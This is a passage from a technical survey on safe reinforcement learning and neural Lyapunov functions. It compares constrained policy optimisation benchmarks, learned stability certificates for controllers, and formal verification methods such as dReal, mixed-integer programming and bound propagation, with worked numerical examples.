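| CarGoal | 26.67 / 27.4 | 27.70 / 26.8 | 27.11 / 24.0 |
| PointButton | 7.02 / 25.0 | 9.05 / 24.1 | 10.15 / 24.4 |
| PointGoal | 22.58 / 26.9 | 21.78 / 22.0 | 23.79 / 23.7 |

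CPO ended above the limit on four of these tasks, by as much as 8.3, and PPO-Lag on three, by at most 1.8. CPO was therefore not the safer algorithm at the end, even though it has the stronger guarantee for each update. According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), CPO never exceeds the limit by more than a second-order error term. That term is small only if the update is small, and the practical algorithm also has to estimate the safety cost from samples.

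Other benchmarks rank the two families differently. In *SteinGate* (2026), the Lagrangian methods stayed above the limit for long periods, while CPO stayed near or above it, with frequent violations during training. *SB-TRPO* (2025) uses a stricter criterion, the probability that a run is safe. In its experiments, PPO-Lag often had poor rewards, poor safety or both. CPO was safer on some of the harder tasks, but often with negative rewards, and no algorithm came close to perfect safety on those tasks.

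None of the eleven algorithms that Belouadah and colleagues compared with CSPO uses a Lyapunov function. CPO's results are a reasonable guide to how well parameter projection performs, since it has the same constraint, but a poor guide to action projection, which did better than parameter projection in many of Chow and colleagues' experiments.

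## What changed when a neural network learned the Lyapunov function?

Chow and colleagues could compute a Lyapunov function from a safe baseline policy because they only wanted to limit a cost. Others needed one to prove that a system reaches a goal or an equilibrium. Perkins and Barto derived theirs from energy or LQR, and Berkenkamp and colleagues assumed one was given. From 2018 on, several groups trained neural networks to find the function, mainly because hand-built functions certified regions of the wrong shape.

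### The problem of shape

A quadratic function can certify only an ellipsoid. Before neural networks, the main alternative was the sum-of-squares method. It uses a polynomial

v(x) = m(x)ᵀQm(x),

where m(x) is a list of monomials that the designer chooses, such as x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂, and Q is a positive semidefinite matrix. Such a polynomial is a sum of squares, so it is never negative. If the dynamics are also polynomial, a semidefinite programme (a convex optimisation problem over matrices) can look for a Q that makes v positive and decreasing on as large a sublevel set as possible.

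Most robots do not have polynomial dynamics. A pendulum's equation contains a sine, which the designer must replace with a Taylor polynomial, and a torque limit puts a kink in the dynamics that no polynomial reproduces. Choosing which monomials to include is also hard. With two state variables there are 9 monomials of degree 1 to 3, and with six there are 83, so Q soon becomes large. No choice of monomials works for certain very simple systems, which converge from every state but have no polynomial Lyapunov function of any degree, as Chang, Roohi and Gao (2019) point out in *Neural Lyapunov Control*.

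Others had tried neural networks before Richards and colleagues, who cite Petridis and Petridis (2006), *Construction of Neural Network Based Lyapunov Functions*, and Noroozi and colleagues (2008), *Generation of Lyapunov Functions by Neural Networks*. Richards and colleagues say they contributed a network whose structure always makes it a usable Lyapunov candidate.

### A candidate that is positive for all weights

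Richards and colleagues start from the sum-of-squares form. Since m(x)ᵀQm(x) is the squared length of the vector Q^(1/2)m(x), they replace that vector with the output of a neural network φ:

v(x) = φ(x)ᵀφ(x).

The network learns its own features, so nobody has to choose monomials. The function v is the squared length of the network's output, so it is never negative. It must also be zero at the origin and nowhere else, which holds if every layer maps zero to zero and nonzero inputs to nonzero outputs.

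A layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and applies an activation function to each entry of the result. The layers have no constant terms, so zero stays zero. Tanh and the leaky ReLU are suitable activations because they are zero only at zero. An ordinary ReLU is not, because it also turns every negative number into zero. The weight matrix consists of two blocks, one above the other:

G₁ᵀG₁ + εI on top, and G₂ below.

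Training adjusts G₁ and G₂, while ε is a small positive constant. The top block is positive definite for every G₁. Even if training set G₁ and G₂ to zero, the top block would still multiply the input by ε. W therefore never maps a nonzero input to zero, so no layer can have fewer outputs than inputs.

The network's structure guarantees that v is positive, but training has to make v decrease, and a separate check has to confirm that it does.

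### Growing the certified set

Richards and colleagues treat the training as a classification problem. Suppose for now that somebody has labelled each sampled state y = +1 if it lies in the true region of attraction and y = −1 otherwise. The network classifies a state as safe if v(x) < 1. For each state, the loss is

max(0, −y(1 − v(x))) + λ · ((y + 1)/2) · max(0, v(x') − v(x)).

The first term penalises misclassification, and the second penalises any increase in v, only at safe states. The experiment used a λ of 1,000 and divided the second term by v(x) so that states near the origin counted for more. For example, if v rises from 1.30 to 1.31 at a safe state, the first term is 0.3 and the second is 1,000 × 0.01/1.30, or about 7.7. At an unsafe state with v = 0.8, the second term is zero and the loss is 0.2.

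In practice nobody knows the labels, so the algorithm estimates them by simulation. It first finds the largest sublevel set v ≤ c that passes a test on a grid of states, as Berkenkamp and colleagues did. It then samples states from a larger set, v ≤ αc, and simulates the system for T steps from each one. If a trajectory ends inside the certified set, its starting state is safe, because the system converges from any state in that set. The algorithm updates the network with these labels, certifies a new sublevel set and repeats.

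For example, if the algorithm has certified |x| ≤ 0.5 for the cubic system x' = 0.5x + 0.5x³ with v = x², then with α = 5 it samples from |x| ≤ 1.12. A state starting at 0.9 enters the certified set after three steps, but one starting at 1.1 never does. If the algorithm simulated only T = 2 steps, it would wrongly label 0.9 as unsafe. This mistake can slow the growth of the certified set but can't make it unsafe, because the certificate comes from the grid test, not the labels. The certified set may also shrink between rounds, and Richards and colleagues do not prove that it ever fills the true region.

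They tested the method on a simulated pendulum with limited torque and a fixed LQR controller. The network had three layers of 64 tanh units. After 18 rounds of ten training steps each, its certified set had taken on the slanted shape of the true region of attraction and covered most of it. The certified set was larger than both the LQR ellipse and the region from a sixth-degree sum-of-squares polynomial.

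The polynomial did badly mainly because Richards and colleagues had to compute it for a pendulum without a torque limit. The comparison therefore shows what happens when a method cannot represent an important part of the dynamics, and is weaker evidence of how polynomials and networks compare when both can use the right model. It also covers only one system, which has two state variables.

### Learning the controller at the same time

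Richards and colleagues could not enlarge the true region of attraction, because they kept the policy fixed. Chang and colleagues trained the controller and the Lyapunov function together. They work in continuous time, where V has to satisfy V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 and dV/dt < 0 everywhere else. The candidate is an ordinary tanh network with no special structure, so training has to establish all three conditions. To measure how badly a candidate violates them, they define the Lyapunov risk. For N sampled states xᵢ it is

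(1/N) Σ [max(0, −V(xᵢ)) + max(0, dV/dt(xᵢ))] + V(0)².

The first term is positive where V is negative, the second is positive where V increases along the system's trajectories, and the third is positive if V is not zero at the origin. Gradient descent lowers the risk by changing the parameters of both V and the controller.

As an example, consider the system dx/dt = −x + x³ + u with the controller u = −kx. The candidate Lyapunov function is the polynomial V(x) = x² + bx + c instead of a network. The initial values are b = 0.5, c = −0.1 and k = 0, and the sampled states are 1.2 and −0.2.

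At 1.2 the candidate is positive, but the state moves outward at a speed of 0.528, so V rises at a rate of 2.9 × 0.528 = 1.53. At −0.2 both conditions fail, since V = −0.16 and dV/dt = 0.02. The risk is therefore (1.53 + 0.16 + 0.02)/2 + 0.1² = 0.87. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 changes the parameters as follows.

| Parameter | Before | Gradient of the risk | After |
|---|---|---|---|
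| b | 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.454 |
| c | −0.1 | −0.70 | −0.03 |
| k | 0 | −1.73 | 0.173 |

The risk falls to 0.50. Lowering b moves the minimum of V towards the origin, raising c makes V less negative, and raising k makes the controller push harder towards the origin.

Chang and colleagues show that every true Lyapunov function has zero risk, but a function V with zero risk may not be a Lyapunov function. The samples may miss a violation, and V = 0 has zero risk at every state although it does not establish stability.

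### The learner and the falsifier

The method therefore pairs training with a falsifier, which searches the whole domain for a state where V ≤ 0 or dV/dt ≥ 0. As the falsifier, Chang and colleagues use an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula over real numbers can be satisfied. If the solver finds a counterexample, they add it to the training samples and continue training. If it finds none, the conditions hold throughout the searched domain.

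Suppose training on the two samples above gives b = c = 0 and k = 0.5. The risk is now zero, but dV/dt = −3x² + 2x⁴, which is positive for |x| > 1.22. If the domain is |x| ≤ 1.5, the falsifier might return x = 1.4, where dV/dt = 1.80. With this state added, the risk is 1.80/3 = 0.60, and gradient descent improves the controller by raising k again. Once k exceeds 1.25, V decreases throughout the domain, so the falsifier finds no counterexample and the loop ends.

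The falsifier skips a small ball of radius √ε around the origin, because both V and dV/dt approach zero there and numerical errors could produce false counterexamples. Chang and colleagues say that disturbances inside this ball are physically insignificant. But a system can pass the test without being stable at the origin. For example, under dx/dt = x − 400x³ the state moves away from zero and settles at 0.05 or −0.05. The function V = x² decreases wherever |x| > 0.05, so a falsifier that skips |x| < 0.1 finds no violation. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Stability Learning with Nonlinear Control via Inductive Biases*, warn that skipping this region can let through fake Lyapunov functions and controllers that fail to stabilise the system.

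How much this matters depends on the size of the ball relative to the domain. In the final checks of Chang and colleagues, the ball had a radius of 0.2 in a domain of radius 6 for a pendulum, and a radius of 0.1 in a domain of radius 0.5 for a two-link robot.

### Did the region of attraction really grow sixfold?

Chang and colleagues tested the method on four simulated systems. The ducted fan is a model of an aircraft hovering before it lands, and the path-following task is to steer a vehicle along a circle. Chang and colleagues give no unit for the running times, which are presumably in seconds.

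| System | State variables | Time for learning | Time for falsification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 25.5 | 0.6 |
| Path following | 2 | 36.3 | 0.2 |
| Ducted fan | 6 | 1,455 | 51 |
| Two-link robot | 4 | 6,000 | 458 |

They report regions of attraction 300% to 600% larger than those from LQR. El Mabsout (2022), in *Survey on safe robot control via learning*, cites the 600% improvement "in some cases". The learned controller can enlarge the true region of attraction, and the learned Lyapunov function can certify more of it. The experiments do not show how much of the gain comes from each.

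There are also reasons to doubt the size of the gain. For the ducted fan and the two-link robot, Chang and colleagues slightly relaxed the conditions to avoid numerical trouble in the solver. For the pendulum, they describe the LQR region as an ellipse with diameters of 6 and 0.1 and the sum-of-squares region as one with diameters of 1.75 and 1.2, which gives areas of about 0.5 and 1.6. But they say their own region is three times as large as the LQR region, which would make it slightly smaller than the sum-of-squares region they claim to beat. They also report that the sum-of-squares function passed the solver's complete check and that many trajectories escape from its region, but these cannot both be true of the same region under the same controller.

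In *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems*, Wu, Clark and colleagues (2023) reran the method of Chang and colleagues on the pendulum and did not reproduce its gain over LQR. LQR was the best baseline, so the method certified a smaller region than the LQR solution it was supposed to improve on. Wu and colleagues' own algorithm certified a region more than four times as large as LQR's. This was not an exact replication, because they counted a failed verification as a region of size zero, so failed runs may have lowered the average.

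Other work supports the broader claim that a learned controller and Lyapunov function can beat LQR. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (Dai, Landry and colleagues, 2021) extended the loop to neural network controllers and reports better results than LQR on pendulums and on 2D and 3D quadrotors. According to El Mabsout, such a search took three days on a powerful machine.

Wu and colleagues made the loop much faster by finding most counterexamples with gradient ascent on the violation, which takes little compute but can miss some. They called the exact verifier only after a batch of training steps. On the pendulum, this method took about 8 seconds on average. A version that got all its counterexamples from the exact verifier took more than 300 seconds, succeeded in only 80% of runs and certified a smaller region.

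None of these methods learns entirely from scratch. Chang and colleagues initialise the controller with the LQR solution because they found it hard to learn a good controller from random parameters. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) still uses a similar initialisation, and reports that training from random parameters frequently fails for high-dimensional systems.

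### Other ways of building in positivity

If the loss penalizes negative values, the network has to learn positivity and decrease at the same time, and the designer has to choose weights that balance the terms of the loss. Lu and colleagues consider these weights very difficult to tune. Several architectures, including the one Richards and colleagues used, make the candidate positive by construction.

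The simplest way is to add a term that is itself positive. *Learning Neural Maximal Lyapunov Functions on SO(n)* (2026) describes a candidate of the form

‖ψ(x) − ψ(0)‖ + α‖x‖,

where ψ is any ordinary network and α > 0. It can approximate every Lyapunov candidate on a bounded region, except in a neighbourhood of the origin. The exception is easy to see for the function x², because α|x| is larger than x² whenever 0 < |x| < α.

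The added term has to be positive in every direction away from the equilibrium. Lu and colleagues add k log(1 + s²), where s is the sum of the state's deviations from the equilibrium. As printed, this term is zero whenever the deviations cancel, such as at (1, −1), so it does not guarantee positivity as they claim. Summing the squares of the deviations instead would fix this.

An input-convex network is convex in the state because it combines convex functions using only nonnegative weights. One can turn its output h into a Lyapunov candidate with max(0, h(x) − h(0)) + ε‖x‖². The candidate's sublevel sets are convex, so they can't match a region of attraction that bends inward.

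A state-dependent quadratic form, xᵀP(x)x, is more flexible. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) builds the matrix P(x) from a Cholesky factor, a triangular matrix multiplied by its own transpose, so that P(x) is always positive definite. (It describes earlier work as leaving positivity to training or to a later check, which is not true of Richards and colleagues.)

A candidate Lyapunov function can be positive and still have an unsuitable shape. In one dimension, P(x) = 1/(1 + x²)² is always positive, but the resulting candidate V(x) = x²/(1 + x²)² rises only until |x| = 1 and then falls, so V would increase as a state moved from 2 to 1. In continuous time, V also cannot decrease at a point where its gradient is zero, so a valid Lyapunov function has no such point in its region except the equilibrium. The architecture of Richards and colleagues does not rule out such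 points when its layers get wider. *PolarNet* (2026) attributes a family of training difficulties to the lack of architectural guarantees and proposes a network with a single minimum.

Polyak-Łojasiewicz networks, or PLNets, also have a single minimum. The candidate is ½‖G(x) − G(0)‖², where G has as many outputs as inputs and is bi-Lipschitz. This means that the distance between two outputs is always at least μ times and at most ν times the distance between the inputs. It follows that

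½μ²‖x‖² ≤ V(x) ≤ ½ν²‖x‖²,

and that the gradient is never zero away from the origin (where G is differentiable). The bounds also limit how elongated a sublevel set can be. With μ = 0.5 and ν = 2, the farthest point on its boundary is at most four times as far from the origin as the nearest.

To handle the difficult region near the origin, *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) starts from a function that already works there and multiplies it by a learned positive correction. The target function agrees exactly with the known one near the origin, so the network only has to learn its shape farther out.

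### Does the architecture make a difference?

In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) compared six candidate control Lyapunov functions. Each neural candidate had between 321 and 342 parameters, and all six used the same controller architecture. Each controller first learned to imitate LQR, then trained jointly with its candidate. Ledesma Martin and Pauli verified each result on a square of states and, without retraining, extended the verified region outward until a check failed. The table gives the average certified area over five runs before and after this extension.

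| Candidate | Pendulum, before | Pendulum, after | Path tracking, before | Path tracking, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network with penalty | 40 | 194 | 9.8 | 16.0 |
| Ordinary network plus a norm | 25 | 112 | 7.4 | 8.6 |
| Input-convex plus a squared norm | 34 | 212 | 9.3 | 16.2 |
| Input-convex plus a norm | 50 | 256 | 8.7 | 13.0 |
| PLNet | 132 | 821 | 13.6 | 24.2 |
| Quadratic | 60 | 324 | 12.1 | 55.8 |

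The quadratic function did better on average than every neural candidate except the PLNet, and after the extension it had by far the largest region on the path-tracking task. A more flexible function therefore does not necessarily certify a larger region. Guaranteed positivity does not explain the PLNet's success either, because the ordinary network plus a norm is also positive by construction and came last in every column.

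The bounds on the PLNet's shape seem to matter more. Ledesma Martin and Pauli also kept μ at 0.5 and varied ν from 1 to 16, with a single run per setting. The smallest ν, which forces the sublevel sets to be nearly round, gave the largest region on both systems. On the pendulum, the area after extension was 1,511 with ν = 1 and 232 with ν = 16.

This is less surprising than it may seem, because the pendulum task hardly tests a neural network's ability to fit regions with unusual shapes. The motor can produce about eight times the largest torque that gravity exerts, so the pendulum can recover from any angle. The certified set mainly has to fill the square that the verifier checks, and a round set fills a square better than a long, thin one. In the pendulum task of Richards and colleagues, the motor was weak, so the set had to follow the slanted boundary between states that recover and states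 that fall.

The PLNet was also easier to train than the other networks. On the pendulum, it passed verification on the first attempt in all five runs, while the ordinary network with a penalty needed more than five attempts on average. The quadratic function also passed on the first attempt, and the whole procedure took 159 seconds with it, compared with 259 seconds with the PLNet.

### Training towards a stable surrogate

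Pauli and Barreau (2026), in *Joint Learning of Control Lyapunov Functions and Controllers via Stable-by-Design Surrogates*, use a PLNet with a different training target. At each state they compare the actual closed-loop motion f(x) with a corrected version that is certain to lower V. Let q be the direction in which V rises fastest and ω(x) > 0 a required speed of descent, which a second network learns. The surrogate motion is

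f̂(x) = f(x) − q · max(0, qᵀf(x) + ω(x)).

If the system already descends fast enough, the surrogate equals the actual motion. Otherwise the correction removes just enough uphill motion for the surrogate to descend at speed ω. In the cubic example without control, the state 1.2 moves outward at 0.528. With V = x² and ω = 0.3, the correction is 0.828, and the surrogate moves inward at 0.3. Training minimises the squared size of the correction, so the actual system comes to behave like the surrogate.

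The controller is the LQR feedback plus a term that acts only where LQR does not make V fall fast enough. Near the origin, this term shrinks with the square of the distance, and the LQR feedback only in proportion to it. Pauli and Barreau can therefore prove that the origin is locally stable whatever the networks have learned, provided that LQR stabilises the linearised system. This covers the small neighbourhood that the falsifier skips, although the proof does not give its size.

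For stability from every state, their theorem requires the correction to be smaller than ω everywhere outside that neighbourhood. This is equivalent to the ordinary decrease condition, because the correction is smaller than ω exactly when qᵀf(x) is negative, which means that V is decreasing. The surrogate is stable by design, but the real closed-loop system still has to be verified. Pauli and Barreau did not verify it formally, but they checked a grid of states and found violations only near the origin.

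In simulation, their controller converged from all 24 starting states on each of two systems, in all five training runs. On the first system, which has a destabilising cubic term, LQR converged from only 8 of the 24. But a controller built from a known quadratic Lyapunov function using a standard formula also converged from all 24. The experiments therefore show that the method can find a working Lyapunov function without being given one, but they don't show that these systems needed a neural network.

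The controller has no limit on its inputs. On the second system, an oscillator, one version settled in 6 seconds, but its input peaked at 8,614. A version that required slower descent far from the origin settled in 12.6 seconds, and its input peaked at 28.7.

### What the methods need to know

The method of Richards and colleagues requires a fixed policy and a way to observe the next state from any starting state, but not the equations of motion. Their grid test also requires a Lipschitz constant. The algorithm has to try states outside the certified set to find out whether the system recovers, and on a physical pendulum some of those trials would end in a fall. Richards and colleagues suggest running the trials on the mean prediction of a Gaussian process instead, which would let an agent adapt its Lyapunov function as it explores with the algorithm of Berkenkamp and colleagues.

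Chang and colleagues' method needs the system's equations, because the solver works from the formula for dV/dt, but it does not need a finished policy. The methods of Ledesma Martin and Pauli and of Pauli and Barreau also assume known dynamics, and none of the three trains the controller on a reward. They search for a controller that stabilises the system, whereas a reinforcement learning agent also has to find one that achieves high reward.

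## How is a neural Lyapunov function proved correct?

A training loss measures violations only at sampled states, whereas the Lyapunov conditions must hold at every state. Take the system dx/dt = −x on the interval from 0 to 1, with the candidate

V(x) = x − 2 ReLU(x − 0.52) + 2 ReLU(x − 0.54),

where ReLU(z) = max(0, z). V has slope 1 everywhere except between 0.52 and 0.54, where its slope is −1. The state always moves left, so V rises along the motion in that gap. Samples at 0.1, 0.2, …, 1 all miss the gap, and the loss is zero. In one dimension, a thousand random samples would almost certainly find it. But in six dimensions, a cube with sides of 0.02 fills only 6.4 × 10⁻¹¹ of the unit cube, so random sampling would need about 16 billion states on average to hit it once.

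Simulating trajectories does not prove that V is a Lyapunov function either. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, trained controllers for a cart-pole and for a 2D quadrotor, a drone that moves in a vertical plane. After the first of two training stages, every trajectory they simulated converged. Yet every candidate failed formal verification, and gradient ascent also found counterexamples to each one. A trajectory can converge even if V rises along part of it, so the controllers may have worked even though V failed these checks.

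A proof has to show that no state in the domain violates the conditions. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) proves that even the simpler problem of deciding whether a ReLU network is zero at the origin and positive elsewhere is co-NP-complete. One violating state is enough to refute a candidate, but no known algorithm can quickly rule out such states in every case. In practice, verifiers divide the domain into pieces and try to bound V and its rate of change on each piece.

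### SMT solving with dReal

The SMT solver that Chang and colleagues used as their falsifier was dReal, which can handle functions such as sine and tanh. It looks for a state that satisfies the formula

‖x‖² ≥ ε, and either V(x) ≤ 0 or dV/dt ≥ 0.

Here √ε is the radius of the ball around the origin that the solver skips. Because dReal computes with finite precision, it cannot always distinguish a value just below zero from zero. It therefore returns one of two answers:

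- "unsatisfiable", which means that the formula has no solution;
- "δ-satisfiable", which means that a slightly relaxed formula has a solution, where the user chooses the size δ of the relaxation.

A δ-complete algorithm either correctly reports that a formula has no solution or reports that the formula has one when relaxed by δ. The relaxation might turn the violation condition dV/dt ≥ 0 into dV/dt ≥ −δ. With δ = 0.01, the solver dReal may then report a state where dV/dt = −0.005 as a counterexample, although V decreases there. dReal can therefore reject a valid Lyapunov function, but it never accepts an invalid one. False counterexamples do little harm during training because the learner only uses them as extra samples.

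However, δ must be small compared with ε. For dx/dt = −x and V = x², dV/dt = −2x², which is above −0.01 whenever |x| < 0.07. If the excluded ball had a smaller radius than this, dReal could keep returning false counterexamples from just outside it. Chang and colleagues trained with δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.25, which excludes a ball of radius 0.5, and then repeated the check with smaller balls.

*Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (Abate, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020) also puts an SMT solver in the training loop, but uses networks with polynomial activation functions. If the dynamics are polynomial too, the Lyapunov conditions become polynomial inequalities, which a solver can in principle decide exactly. FOSSIL, a later tool from the same group, uses squares as activations and dReal as its verifier.

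The main drawback of dReal is its running time. It took almost 11 hours to check a candidate that Li and colleagues trained for the Van der Pol oscillator, which has only two state variables. It returned no answer for their cart-pole, which has four.

### Mixed-integer programming

If V and the controller are ReLU networks, linear constraints and binary variables can represent them exactly. Suppose the input ẑ of a hidden unit lies between −2 and 3. Its output z = max(0, ẑ) is the only value that satisfies

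ẑ = z − s, 0 ≤ z ≤ 3a, 0 ≤ s ≤ 2(1 − a), with a equal to 0 or 1.

A mixed-integer program can represent each ReLU unit exactly by writing its input as ẑ = z − s, where the output z and the slack s are both nonnegative and a binary variable a forces one of them to be zero. If a = 1, then s = 0 and z = ẑ. If a = 0, then z = 0 and ẑ = −s. A unit whose input cannot change sign within the box of states being checked needs no binary variable. The solver maximises V(x') − V(x) over the box, where x' is the state that follows x. If its upper bound on the maximum is negative, V decreases on every step that starts in the box. Thirty units whose inputs can take either sign allow about a billion combinations of binary values, although a good solver rules out most of them without trying them.

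The constraints must also describe the dynamics. Dai and colleagues (2021) approximated the dynamics with piecewise-linear functions, so their proof applies only to that approximation. Wu and colleagues (2023) bounded the true dynamics above and below by linear functions on each box, which makes the proof valid for the original equations.

The cubic system x' = 0.5x + 0.5x³ shows how straight-line bounds can prove that a Lyapunov function decreases. Let V = |x|, which is a ReLU network with two hidden units. Between 0 and 1, the curve lies below the line joining its endpoints, which is x itself. This line only gives V(x') − V(x) ≤ 0, which doesn't prove that V decreases. If we split the interval at 0.5, the lines become 0.625x and 1.375x − 0.375, and the bounds on V(x') − V(x) become −0.375x and 0.375x − 0.375. These are negative everywhere except at 0 and 1. V does not decrease at 1 because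 x' = x there. Every method has the same difficulty at 0, because V cannot decrease at the equilibrium.

### Bound propagation with two hidden units

Bound propagation calculates how far a network's output can vary over a box by passing bounds from layer to layer. As an example, take a mass on a frictionless spring, with position x₁ and velocity x₂:

dx₁/dt = x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₁ + u.

For V = ½(x₁² + x₂²), the spring terms cancel and dV/dt = x₂u. Let the controller be a network with two hidden units:

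h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), u = h₂ − h₁.

On the box 1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 2, 0.2 ≤ x₂ ≤ 0.6, the velocity is positive, so V decreases exactly when u is negative.

Interval bound propagation describes each interval by its centre and radius. A layer with weights W and biases b turns centres c into Wc + b and radii r into |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The inputs here have centres 1.5 and 0.4 and radii 0.5 and 0.2.

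| Quantity | Centre | Radius | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 1.9 | 0.7 | 1.2 to 2.6 |
| x₁ − x₂ | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 to 1.8 |
| u = h₂ − h₁ | −0.8 | 1.4 | −2.2 to 0.6 |

Both hidden units have positive inputs, so ReLU leaves their intervals unchanged. The computed upper bound on u is 0.6, which proves nothing. On this box, u actually equals (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂) = −2x₂, which is at most −0.4. The computed bound is too loose because the method treats h₁ and h₂ as independent. To reach 0.6, x₁ would have to be 2 in one unit and 1 in the other.

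Branch and bound tightens the upper bound by dividing the box into smaller boxes and repeating the calculation on each. Halving the range of x₁ lowers the bound from 0.6 to 0.1, and dividing the range into quarters lowers the bound to −0.15, which is negative and so completes the proof. Linear bound propagation needs no divisions in this example because it carries forward linear functions of the inputs instead of numbers, so the two x₁ terms cancel and leave −2x₂.

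If a ReLU unit's input can change sign, linear bound propagation encloses the unit's output between two lines. For an input ẑ between −2 and 3, the upper line is 0.6(ẑ + 2), which gives 1.2 at ẑ = 0, where the true output is 0. Smaller boxes reduce this error.

The verifier α,β-CROWN combines linear bounds with branch and bound and processes many boxes at once on a graphics processor. In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) ran it on models trained with Wu and colleagues' method. It took 129 seconds for a cart-pole, compared with 448 for mixed-integer programming, and 217 seconds for a planar aircraft with six state variables, compared with 1,935. Mixed-integer programming was slightly faster on a pendulum because starting up took most of α,β-CROWN's 11 seconds.

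Bound propagation is harder in continuous time, because dV/dt multiplies the gradient of V by the dynamics, and linear bounds on products are loose. Li and colleagues derived tighter bounds for the derivatives of tanh and sigmoid. They also found a way to search for the largest level of V they could certify without repeating the whole proof. When their verifier finds a counterexample near the edge of the region, it adjusts the level to exclude that state and keeps the boxes it has already proved. It checked six two-dimensional examples in 3 to 4 seconds each, where dReal took between 2 minutes and 11 hours, but it needed 21 hours for the cart-pole.

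### Enumerating the pieces of a ReLU network

A ReLU network divides the state space into polytopes and is an affine function (linear plus a constant) on each one. The small controller above has four such pieces, separated by the lines x₁ + x₂ = 0 and x₁ − x₂ = 0. Hyperlyve, the tool built by Yarbrough and colleagues, lists all the pieces of V inside a given box and checks them one at a time.

Hyperlyve lists the pieces by starting from one and crossing each of its faces into the neighbouring piece, where at least one hidden unit has switched on or off. It repeats this until it finds no new pieces. In a deep network, each piece of the first layer contains its own pieces of the second, so many processors can work on different parts without coordinating. Hyperlyve listed the 6.4 million pieces of one network with eight inputs in 16 minutes.

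When V is affine on each piece of a polytope partition, its positivity can be checked at the corners, because an affine function on a polytope is smallest at a corner. The decrease condition requires dV/dt = g·f(x) to be negative, where g is the gradient of V. Since g is constant on each piece, only the dynamics f need bounding. V has a kink at the border between two pieces, where its rate of change is that of the piece the state is moving into. A bound on dV/dt that is negative on every piece, including its edges, therefore covers the kinks too.

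This separation helps most with complicated systems. For a two-link robot arm with a neural network controller, Hyperlyve verified V in 143 seconds, while α,β-CROWN did not finish within an hour. But on the three-variable Lorenz system, with parameters for which every trajectory converges to the origin, Hyperlyve took 12 seconds and Vibecheck, another general verifier, took 8.

The robot arm also shows how hard a violation can be to find late in training. An early candidate broke the conditions in 545 pieces, and a late one broke them in only one. Hyperlyve found that violation in 13 seconds, while α,β-CROWN took 53 minutes.

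### What happens inside the excluded ball?

Like dReal, the other verifiers leave out a neighbourhood of the equilibrium. Hyperlyve excludes a cube that extends 10⁻⁶ from the origin in each direction, and other tools exclude a larger region.

If V decreases everywhere in a region of attraction outside the excluded ball, trajectories reach the ball but may not stay there. Suppose V = x₁² + 100x₂² and the ball has radius 0.1. V reaches 1 at the top of the ball, so a state could leave there and drift almost to x₁ = 1, ten times the ball's radius, while V keeps decreasing.

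Li and colleagues exclude a sublevel set V ≤ c₁ instead of a ball. They prove that V decreases wherever c₁ ≤ V ≤ c₂, and that no trajectory leaves the domain. Every trajectory that starts with V ≤ c₂ therefore enters the inner set in finite time and stays there. There it may still circle or settle at a point other than the origin. Ledesma Martin and Pauli also exclude a region, and accordingly claim at most practical stability, meaning that the state ends up near the equilibrium.

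Because the check skips the excluded region, it can even miss that the origin is not an equilibrium. Li and colleagues report this fault in the controllers of Chang and colleagues, and it makes the convergence guarantee unsound. A vehicle following a circle, for example, has to keep steering when it is exactly on the path, so the controller must output the right nonzero value there. Both Li and colleagues and Yang and colleagues build this value into the controller.

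A linear approximation can often close the gap. Consider a pendulum near the upright position, with no torque limit:

θ̈ = sin θ + u, with u = −2θ − 2θ̇.

Near θ = 0 this is approximately θ̈ = −θ − 2θ̇, which is stable. Write x = (θ, θ̇) and the linear system as dx/dt = Ax. Solving AᵀP + PA = −I gives

xᵀPx = 1.5θ² + θθ̇ + 0.5θ̇²,

which falls at the rate ‖x‖² along the linear system. The real system differs from it by sin θ − θ, which is at most |θ|³/6 in size. This adds (θ + θ̇)(sin θ − θ) to the rate of change, so

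d(xᵀPx)/dt ≤ −‖x‖² + 0.24‖x‖⁴.

The right-hand side is negative for 0 < ‖x‖ ≤ 2. The sublevel set xᵀPx ≤ 1.17 lies inside that ball and contains every state within 0.8 of the origin. Therefore, if a neural Lyapunov function shows that the state enters an excluded ball of radius 0.2, the quadratic function proves that the state then converges to the origin.

The argument needs a closed-loop system that is differentiable at the equilibrium, a linear part that is strictly stable, and a bound on the remainder. A ReLU controller with a kink at the equilibrium has no linear approximation there, so each piece that meets there would need a separate check, using the same quadratic function for all of them.

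### Why is decrease on a box not enough?

One of Yarbrough and colleagues' examples is

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₁x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₂.

This system converges from every state but has no polynomial Lyapunov function that works everywhere. Hyperlyve found a ReLU function that decreases throughout the box |x₁| ≤ 10, |x₂| ≤ 10, apart from the tiny hole at the origin. But from the corner (10, 10), x₁ initially grows at a rate of 90, so the state leaves the box immediately. x₁ peaks at about 8,100, when x₂ has fallen to 1. The state eventually returns, but the decrease inside the box doesn't prove that it will, because the function hasn't been checked outside the box. In another system, a state that leaves the box might settle somewhere else.

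Yarbrough and colleagues conclude that the system is asymptotically stable throughout the box. Their tests check only that V is positive and decreases, so without further analysis the guaranteed region of attraction is only a sublevel set of V that fits inside the box. Their epidemic models are an exception if the box is the full range of infection levels from 0 to 1, because a level at 1 can only fall and a level at 0 cannot go negative, so trajectories stay inside.

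In discrete time, a state can also jump out of the checked domain and land where V is low but nobody has verified that V decreases. Ledesma Martin and Pauli prevent this by surrounding the domain with a shell wide enough to contain the landing point of every jump out. They choose c below the smallest value of V in the shell. If a state in the domain has V(x) < c, its successor has a lower value, so it cannot be in the shell and must still be in the domain.

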